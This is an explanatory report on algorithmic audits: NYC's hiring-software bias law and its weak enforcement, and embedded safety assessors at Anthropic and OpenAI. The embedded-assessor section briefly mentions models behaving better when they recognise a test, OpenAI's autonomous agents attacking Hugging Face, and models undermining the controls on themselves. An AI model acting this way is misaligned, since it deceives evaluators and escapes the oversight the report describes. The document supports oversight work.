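Auditors can reuse the Pilot Parliaments photographs, but a social media feed is hard to test the same way twice because it changes with each user and each update. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) tried to repeat earlier audits of TikTok's recommendations and found the results hard to reproduce and quickly out of date. TikTok changed so often that the researchers had to rewrite their testing code during the project. If a second audit of such a system gives a better result, the company may have repaired something, or the auditors may have measured something different.

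### What usually follows bad publicity

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) gives two other examples of organizations changing course after outside scrutiny. Twitter stopped using an automatic image-cropping system for most previews after people complained of bias. In the Netherlands, the agency that pays student grants gave outside auditors data on an algorithm it used. The auditors found that the algorithm discriminated, and the people affected then obtained redress. Such examples are easier to find than ignored audits, so we cannot infer from them how often publicity works.

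In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined 1,060 incidents from a public repository of AI controversies and recorded what happened after each one. The party responsible made a public statement (including apologies, denials and excuses) in 51% of cases. Technical changes to the AI system followed in 10.6%, and the permanent withdrawal of a product or feature in 4.4%.

These figures probably understate repairs, since the repository relies mostly on news reports and a company can fix a flaw without announcing it. Some incidents involved people misusing AI, for example to make fake nude pictures, so there may have been no defect to repair. A language model also classified most of the cases. It agreed with human coders 87% of the time on what action had followed, and a 13% error rate is large when the category of interest covers only about a tenth of the incidents. Even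 so, the gap between 51% and 10.6% is wide. Most of these incidents were not formal audits with a benchmark and a promised retest, and a company that doesn't expect a retest can more easily issue a statement and do nothing more.

Many audits are never published. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) reports that a search for audits and assessments of AI systems in the Global South over the past decade found fewer than twenty published ones. It found no fully published independent audit of a deployed system in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. In Latin America, auditors completed reviews of a child-welfare system and an employment system, but nobody released the results.

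Outside auditors who plan to publish may also face legal threats. Buolamwini and Gebru needed only the access the companies already offered the public, but auditors of other systems often have to collect data without the company's help. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) reports that some companies have invoked anti-hacking laws or filed civil suits to stop such auditors.

### Flaws that cost the seller no customers

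Publicity works as an incentive when it harms the seller. Anyone can see that a service has called a woman a man. By contrast, a clinic using the triage product described earlier would have no reason to suspect that the software was cutting off the ends of long notes. An audit could reveal the flaw, but to act on it, the clinic would have to understand the report, know that its own product contained the faulty library and have another product to switch to. Buyers may also care less about a flaw when it harms other people. Xiao and colleagues mention an analytics system from the consultancy McKinsey meant to deal with violence at the Rikers Island jail in New York. The news organisation ProPublica published a critical investigation, but the system stayed in use, and the jail's inmates had no way to switch to another.

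Bad publicity puts pressure on companies by damaging their brands, but many suppliers of AI components have no brand that the public would recognise. If an integrator sells a hiring or medical product under its own name, its customers may never learn whose model the product uses. Naming the model's developer then puts little pressure on either company. Naming the integrator would probably work better, but auditors first have to find out which products contain the model. This is one reason some governments have moved from voluntary audits to legally required ones.

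A volunteer who gives software away has no sales to lose. Bad publicity might embarrass a volunteer into making a repair, but it might also lead them to abandon the project, since the criticism comes with more unpaid work. Publishing a vulnerability before a fix exists also puts users in danger, so people have to report it privately first.

Jaiswal and colleagues tested two open-source face-analysis tools on their cricket photographs. Deepface misclassified 74% of the women from the four Global South countries, and Libfaceid misclassified 85%. Both did far worse than any of the commercial services.

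But because Deepface is open, the researchers could also try to repair it themselves. They fine-tuned it on just 16 photographs, one man and one woman from each country. On a separate set of test pictures, its accuracy for women from the Global South rose from 30% to 89%, while its accuracy for men from the other four countries fell from 100% to 86%. A maintainer would have had to decide whether to accept that loss or look for a better fix. With 32 photographs, accuracy for the men recovered to 93%, but accuracy for the women fell to 80%. Outsiders could not have done the same with Microsoft's or Amazon's closed models. For a free tool, a published audit may do more good by prompting a capable user to repair the tool than by shaming its developer.

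## An audit required by law: New York City's rule on hiring software

Two researchers chose to test the three companies in the Gender Shades audits. New York City, by contrast, requires audits of one kind of AI by law. Since July 2023, employers there may not use certain software to screen job applicants unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published the results. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, the city was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

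### Which hiring tools count

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to "automated employment decision tools". These are programs that use machine learning, statistics or other AI techniques to give people a score, rank, label or recommendation, and that substantially assist or replace human judgement. A program that ranks CVs could qualify, but a spreadsheet or a transcription program does not. The law covers screening at any stage of hiring or promotion, but only for people who have applied for a particular job or are up for promotion, so an employer may search a CV database with unaudited software.

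The law's scope depends largely on the word "substantially", which the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, defined in a rule. The law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people reached in other ways. If an employer bases 40% of its decision on a program's ranking, 30% on an interview and 30% on references, the law applies. If the employer changes those weights to 33%, 34% and 33%, the law no longer applies, even though the program is the same and most of the decisions probably are too.

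For a covered tool, the employer must obtain a new audit every year. The auditor cannot have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and cannot work for the employer or the vendor or hold a financial stake in either. The employer must post a summary on its website that gives the source of the data and the results for each group. It must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. The notice must say which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess and explain how to ask for a different selection process, though under DCWP's rule the employer doesn't have to offer one. Employment agencies have the same duties.

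The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

### How to calculate an impact ratio

The central figure in the audit is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its members who move forward, and divides it by the highest selection rate of any group.

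Suppose 100 men and 80 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 50 of the men and 30 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 37.5%, so the women's impact ratio is 37.5 ÷ 50 = 0.75. American employment regulators have long used 0.80, or four-fifths, as a rule-of-thumb threshold. A lower ratio is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove discrimination. Here, selecting two more women would raise their rate to 40% and the ratio to 0.80.

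When a tool scores applicants without selecting any, the auditor finds the median score of all the applicants and the share of each group that scored above it. Suppose five men score 91, 84, 77, 70 and 52, and five women score 88, 73, 66, 61 and 48. The median is 71.5. Three of the men and two of the women are above it, which gives rates of 60% and 40% and an impact ratio of 0.67. If the employer interviewed only people who scored over 80, it would interview two men and one woman, and the ratio would be 0.50. The law requires only the first figure, so the published ratio can look better than the ratio for the interviews.

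The auditor has to calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by both together. The combined figures can reveal a gap that the separate ones hide, as in this invented example:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 100 | 60 | 60% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.67 |
| White men | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.67 |
| White women | 100 | 60 | 60% | 1.00 |

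Men and women each have a selection rate of 50% overall, and so do Black and white applicants. An audit that examined sex and race only separately would report perfect ratios of 1.00.

Ratios for small groups are unreliable. In one of the city's own examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The auditor may therefore leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, though the summary must still give the group's size and selection rate. *Null Compliance* found that published audits left out 20% of their ratios for this reason, mostly ratios for Indigenous groups.

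Employers that use the same tool can also share an audit of their combined data, provided each has contributed its own. This saves money, but it can hide a low ratio at one employer. For example, five employers might each receive applications from 100 men and 100 women and select 50 of the men. If four of them also select 50 women but the fifth selects only 30, the combined ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.92. The fifth employer does not have to publish its own ratio, which is 0.60.

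An impact ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good workers. A program that chose people at random would score close to 1.00 on a large enough sample. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### What the law requires after a bad result

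DCWP's guidance confirms that this law does not require an employer to repair a tool or take any other specific action, whatever the results of a bias audit. In another of the city's worked examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.47 for white men. An employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool until the next audit was due.

Other laws still prohibit discrimination. Under the guidance, employers should consult those laws after an audit, and DCWP passes discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. But DCWP enforces only the audit, publication and notice requirements.

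The guidance also makes employers, not vendors, responsible for the audit. Most employers lease their tools and usually can't retrain the vendor's model. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 could ask the vendor for a better version, switch to another product or stop using such tools. It could also give the tool's score slightly less weight than the interview. The law would then no longer apply, and the employer wouldn't have to publish audit results, even though the model hadn't changed.

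The law therefore depends on publicity. As *Null Compliance* describes it, the idea is that applicants will avoid employers with biased tools, federal regulators may take an interest, and employers will then demand fairer products. None of this can happen unless employers publish the audits and people find them.

### Looking for audits at 391 employers

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers. They behaved like keen job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The researchers checked what the students found and wrote to the employers. The employers' replies revealed two audits that the students had missed.

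*Null Compliance* reports 18 audits and 13 notices in total. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had published both. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) also suggests that few employers published audits, citing a count of 19 in the law's first six months.

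The study doesn't show how many of the 95% of employers without a published audit were breaking the law. Such an employer might not use hiring software at all. It might use a tool but give other factors at least as much weight, in which case the law doesn't apply. It might have emailed its notices to applicants, which the students couldn't see because they didn't apply for the jobs. Or it might be breaking the law. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart because they don't know how much weight an employer gives a score. The researchers call this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. Another employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

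The published audits were very favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.80. But people in the audit industry told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, and maybe most, fall below that line. Several audit firms said some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer had removed an audit with ratios below 0.80 for two groups before the students began looking, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York. This suggests that employers were publishing good results and withholding bad ones, but the study cannot prove it, and the tools in the published audits may really have been that even-handed.

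### Test complaints and 32 companies

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, then examined how well DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In audit report 2024-N-6, published on 2 December 2025, the Comptroller concluded that DCWP had no effective enforcement system, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

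DCWP mostly waited for complaints, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling 311, the city's general hotline, with complaints about hiring software. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of the violation. The small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence of how many employers were breaking the law.

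Even a perfect hotline would have missed many violations. On its web page about the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, DCWP invites people to report employers that skipped the audit or the notice, and in its guidance it asks them to include the name and type of the tool. But an applicant who never received a notice may not know that the employer used a tool, let alone which one, so the worst violations are the least likely to produce a complaint.

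DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and had found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. Nobody had fully investigated the potential violations, so the true number may be lower. Because the review covered only companies that had published audits, it could not show what was happening at the much larger number of employers that had published nothing.

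The agency had written an "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews and could ask the city's Office of Technology and Innovation for technical help, but DLA Piper reports that it used neither when deciding whether companies had broken the law. The Comptroller's audit also found that the agency could look for violations without waiting for a complaint, but rarely did. *Null Compliance* had assumed that the law did not let DCWP investigate without one.

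The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, including sending complaints to the right place, finding out why so few people complained, looking for violations without waiting for complaints, and using the technical office's help to check audits. DCWP agreed to adopt ten in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions, better tracking of complaints, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations itself, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. The agency said that limited resources forced it to rely mainly on complaints and that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations, though the second reason is weak because it had hardly looked for them.

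Vilda Vera Mayuga, who then led the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, told the City Council about five months before the audit came out that the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Mayuga said the agency had tried to balance the needs of businesses against the rights of applicants, and favoured educating employers first.

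### Who had a reason to act

An employer with a bad audit had good reason to hide it. Suppose its tool has an impact ratio of 0.70 and it uses the tool for 100 days without publishing the audit. The fines could reach about $150,000, but if the chance of getting caught is 1%, the expected cost is only $1,500. Publishing the result could help someone sue for discrimination. In 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the first federal case over discrimination by hiring software. If publishing raises the chance of a similar settlement by just one percentage point, the expected cost is $3,650. These probabilities are invented, but they show how a cautious lawyer could advise a client to break the city's law. An employer that never commissions an audit also avoids learning anything that a court could later use against it. The iTutorGroup software rejected older applicants, and Local Law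 144 doesn't require auditors to check for age bias.

Vendors can change their models, but they have no duties under the law. *Null Compliance* explains that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. A vendor still has a commercial reason to arrange an audit, since employers need one before they can use its product. For the same reason, the vendor has an interest in a passing grade, and it may also supply the data for the audit.

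The employer or the vendor usually hires the auditor. The rule forbids the auditor from having a financial interest in either, but it still lets the employer or vendor choose and pay the auditor, both of which the Gujarat experiment changed. The city does not approve auditors or repeat their calculations. A public comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the city's page for the final rule, asked for auditors to be regulated too.

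Applicants have the most to lose from a biased tool but can do little with an audit, and those who need the job will probably apply anyway. The students often failed to find the documents, after clicking through 17 to 19 pages on average. None of the audits explained the results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Even an applicant who understood the ratios would not know whether the employer's human recruiters were fairer, because no law requires employers to publish their recruiters' ratios.

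Each investigation took up DCWP staff time in a field the agency did not know well, and hardly anyone was complaining. An agency in that position tends to give priority to other work.

### A more aggressive agency in 2026

Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, has since become the agency's commissioner under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) advised companies in April to reassess how they comply with the city's rules. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November the agency had a bigger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. WilmerHale counts algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and tells companies to list any automated hiring tools they use.

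In February, DCWP (2026) announced citywide inspections of employment agencies and sent compliance notices to more than 270 of them. The campaign targeted agencies that exploit job seekers, not hiring software, but it shows that DCWP can look for violations without waiting for complaints. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. None of these steps was a case under Local Law 144, so employers still have little evidence that they will be penalised for ignoring it.

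### The case for starting small

The law's defenders can point out that the city had no template to copy. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) cites Local Law 144 as an example of states and cities acting on their own because the country has no comprehensive AI law. A simple calculation that is the same for every employer is also easier to introduce than a legal definition of a fair algorithm. If the city had banned every tool with a ratio below 0.80, employers would have had even more reason to keep their tools outside the law's scope, and some tools would have failed by chance because of small samples.

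Despite its criticism, *Null Compliance* accepts that the law created a market for auditors and may have made some employers think harder about what their tools do. One company told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs to comply with the law. Any bias in the software can no longer affect hiring for those jobs, but the company's recruiters may be no less biased.

The researchers suggest extending the law to any program that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer claims to give it. They also suggest that employers file their audits in one public database, where a missing audit would be easier to spot, and that lawmakers set a minimum impact ratio. They note that the law has no safe harbour, a rule that would protect employers from some legal action when they publish an audit. Such a rule would give employers less reason to hide bad results,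 but it could also leave rejected applicants with less chance of compensation, unless it protected only employers that then fixed the problem.

Two newer state laws take different approaches. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on a protected group, as the Washington Legal Foundation explains. This targets the harm directly, but someone still has to discover it. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires detailed notices instead of an audit. It also lets courts consider an employer's efforts to test for bias when deciding discrimination claims, so employers there may have a reason to test even though the law doesn't require it.

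## Outside assessors working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

New York City required employers to buy audits but gave them little reason to fear skipping one. In autumn 2026, two leading AI developers let outside assessors work inside their companies, though no American law required it. These "embedded assessors" work at the company for a time and can see internal systems and records that the public cannot. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced its arrangement in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Its assessors are six staff from METR, the non-profit that had tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

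### Why testing the finished model was too late

Outside evaluators used to receive a model shortly before its release, after the company had made most of the decisions about it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes three problems with this. Companies use new models internally long before they sell them, so a model can do damage before any outsider has tested it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

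The argument grew stronger in 2026, when OpenAI's autonomous AI systems attacked the hosting platform Hugging Face. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, points out that testing the final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised them "employee-like access" too, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

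OpenAI had worked with outside testers for years, but on tighter terms. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it published extracts from its contracts. Testers had to submit their work for OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. The contracts treated the output of unreleased models, any findings made by using them, and the contract terms as confidential. OpenAI said it used its approval to check confidentiality and accuracy. Several testers did publish reports, but readers could not know what OpenAI had declined to approve.

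### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR's team company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk staff, and encouraged employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. These details come from a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic compared the team to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic gave up the right to block them. Anthropic can still remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built.

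METR published the first result of this access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. It assessed how much faster Anthropic was improving its models now that AI did part of the work. This matters for safety because a company that improves its models faster has less time to understand each one before the next arrives. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

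METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. It also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, but called this guess substantially uncertain. An outsider without Anthropic's internal records would have had much less evidence for either estimate.

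Readers have to take much of this on trust, though. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. For this report, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a much wider right than the one it described in October. The assessment began in August, two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference. Anthropic said it removed the evidence because it could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, but the removal also protects Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell how much each consideration mattered.

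### Four narrower assessments at OpenAI

OpenAI divided the work among four organisations, each with a defined subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out terms for a six-week assessment starting in early December. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of the other two organisations.

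| Arrangement | Subject | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk staff |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and staff |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records |
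| Transluce at OpenAI | How good OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour are | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Model internals |

METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, and it has a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire is less like an auditor, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the results to improve their models. It will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

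Transluce, a non-profit research lab, wrote that its access was "not comparable" to that of an employee. It may ask for more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. OpenAI also has to approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening seems reasonable, since the assessors will see valuable secrets. But OpenAI could also use this power to keep out people who tend to ask awkward questions, so it matters that Transluce has promised to report which requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

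The most contentious restrictions are on conversations with staff. Apollo Research can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff message one another. This worries Von Arx because employees are the people who tell an assessor what it has missed. An engineer with concerns is also less likely to speak up if the company will hear about the conversation first. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded assessment yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

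### Money, redactions and delays

Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce or its staff either, though it covers computing, equipment and desk space. In 2025 OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors regardless of the result, and some declined. METR can afford to refuse payment because others fund it. In August 2026 it reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

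This removes half of the conflict of interest that corrupted Gujarat's factory audits. The other half remains because the company still picks the assessor. An unpaid assessor also needs the company to grant access. Transluce hopes to return to OpenAI in early 2027 for a broader assessment, whose details are not final, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. That kind of incentive may influence which questions even an honest assessor decides to press.

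Both companies may remove confidential material from the reports, but assessors can now tell readers about the removals, which is an improvement since 2025. METR may describe Anthropic's redactions in general terms and say whether it thinks they were justified. Apollo Research says OpenAI is not allowed to ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Transluce can disclose any restriction by OpenAI that meaningfully affected its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. Readers who compare that statement with the notice on the November report can see that they should rely less on the November report.

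OpenAI's terms also bar Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Transluce will have access to at least one. Internal use was a large part of the reason for embedding assessors. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that sits above the company's management, but not to the public.

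The other limit is that Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell its assessors unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a safety test was switched off for a week, the assessors can report the gap if it shows in the logs. If the logs are gone and OpenAI declines to confirm the statement, the assessors can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits their conclusions.

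OpenAI's principles for assessors also include a period for fixing problems before findings are published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). When the finding is a weakness in a safeguard, this is the same precaution as coordinated disclosure of a software flaw. That reason for delay doesn't apply when the finding is that the company misjudged a risk. METR published its report on Anthropic one week after the work ended.

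### From finding to repair

METR reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents in October 2026, and OpenAI then widened the coverage. One tester from METR and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing the monitoring, before the November agreements began. OpenAI controlled the monitoring and had just been through a public scandal over its agents, so conditions for a quick repair were about as favourable as they could be.

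In an older example, before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it trained copies of them to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could do after release. It asked outside assessors to review the procedure, because few organisations could afford to repeat the experiment, and their advice improved the final procedure. OpenAI also published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Doing this takes little effort and would make any audit more useful.

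An outside review can lead to changes in a document. After reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of AI automating its research, METR (2026) issued an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly. Such revisions make the public record more accurate, but improving a report's argument does not by itself make any model safer.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR could publish that it disagreed with Anthropic, and did, but it could not make Anthropic adopt its view. At OpenAI, Transluce can take a dispute about access or redactions to senior executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee,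 but its published terms do not oblige OpenAI to repair anything it finds.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had described a fuller system. It defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. An auditor would check a developer's safety and security claims against non-public evidence, and would also judge the developer's practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, the theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

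They argue that auditors should examine the whole company because testing one part of it can lead to a false conclusion about the rest. Risk comes from the interaction of software, computing hardware and management. For example, a model might refuse every dangerous request in a test, and so pass an audit that looked only at the model, while the company stores its weights where a thief could copy them and then remove the refusals. The attack on Hugging Face is a similar example involving internal use.

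Since audits can differ so much in depth, the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to tell readers how much confidence a conclusion deserves:

- AAL-1 matches the best practice of early 2026. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for frontier AI generally.
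- AAL-2 requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word, so the auditor can say more about risk across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.
- AAL-3 would take still less for granted and cover the company's systems and procedures more fully. It is not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.
- AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out any deception by the company serious enough to matter. It is not feasible yet either.

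Nobody has published an official level for the new arrangements. METR's access at Anthropic seems to approach AAL-2, at least on the questions METR has examined. Transluce's six weeks with selected tests look closer to AAL-1. Neither assessor could rule out that the company had withheld something.

The paper also proposes that audit conclusions expire. Each conclusion would list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them changed, for instance when the company released a new model. Periodic in-depth reviews would cover things that change slowly, such as safety culture, while automated checks would track the systems that change daily. This would require far more continuous oversight than visits of six weeks and four months provide.

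Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready to use the language of auditing. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and scientists have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. An assessor therefore often has to give an expert opinion, and if the evidence behind it stays secret, other experts can't challenge it and the science doesn't improve. On this view, the redactions in METR's November report harmed the science as well as the report itself. Brundage and colleagues accept more confidentiality because they think some details should stay secret and experts have to interpret the rest. The two positions can be reconciled only if companies publish much more of the evidence than Anthropic did in November.

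### Insurance, government contracts and liability

Brundage and colleagues doubt that companies will adopt audits quickly enough out of goodwill, so they look for others who could make companies want them, such as insurers. Suppose an insurer that knows nothing about an AI company's safeguards charges $5 million a year to cover harm caused by its models, but would charge $4 million after a good audit. An audit costing $600,000 would then pay for itself within a year, and the insurer would stand to lose money if the auditor was wrong.

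This works only if the policy covers AI, and by the start of 2026 some insurers had asked for permission to exclude AI risks. Brundage and colleagues urged governments to approve or reject those requests quickly. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, had prepared optional clauses for use from January 2026 that remove generative AI from general liability cover. An insurer that excludes AI risks has no reason to inspect for them. But the AI company or its customer then carries the risk, which could create a market for specialist cover. One start-up, the AI Underwriting Company, already ties insurance for AI agents to audits of them.

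Governments can require audits more directly through their purchasing. The paper proposes that agencies write audits into their contracts, with stricter requirements in fields such as health and defence, and that frontier companies selling to the government hold explicit insurance for AI harms. This would affect only companies that want government contracts, which would have to find an auditor and an insurer. An agency under pressure to buy quickly may also accept a superficial audit.

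All of this depends on liability, because a company that never expects to pay for harm has little reason to insure against it. For auditors, the paper recommends safe harbours that would protect good-faith auditing and safety research, including some that the company did not invite. The protection would apply only to work that follows established best practice. It must not leave a gap in liability, so an auditor who carelessly passed a dangerous system should still be held responsible.

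The paper also calls for accreditation and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that inspects American accounting firms. Its many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the AI Underwriting Company, all of which could gain work if governments took the advice. That doesn't make the advice wrong, but governments would be wise to hear also from the companies that would pay for these measures and the public they are meant to protect.

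### Access that a company can withdraw

The strongest argument for voluntary access is that it is already happening. Anthropic made its commitment in September, and METR had published a substantial report by early November. New York City's hiring law dates from 2021 but did not come into force until July 2023, even though the calculation it requires fits on one page. Willing companies may also be more forthcoming. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR, whereas employees facing a hostile inspector would probably call a lawyer first. Nobody has settled how to assess a frontier developer from the inside, so lawmakers could learn which terms of access matter from a few pilots on different terms.

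Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it and that METR has too few staff for the job. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to stand aside. The comparison with bank examiners also fails on authority, because a bank cannot send its examiners home and their regulator can order changes.

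The objection about social ties seems less serious than the one about power. Few people can assess frontier models, and most of them know each other. A regulator hiring today would recruit from the same small group, though it could impose cooling-off periods and would not need the company's permission to stay.

OpenAI's experience suggests that voluntary terms can weaken without anyone formally withdrawing them. Altman promised employee-like access in September, but the November agreements fell well short of it. OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. Mowshowitz finds that plausible and is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but concludes that the agreements did not meet Altman's pledge. Publicity offers some protection against a company expelling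 its assessors, because it would have to do so in public, but less against a company that keeps them and refuses their next request.

### What California, New York and the European Union require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part. SB 53 does not require an outside audit, so a developer could comply by reporting that it used hardly any outside evaluators. But the law penalises false statements about catastrophic risk, and a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer whose framework describes embedded assessors therefore cannot drop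 them without disclosing the change.

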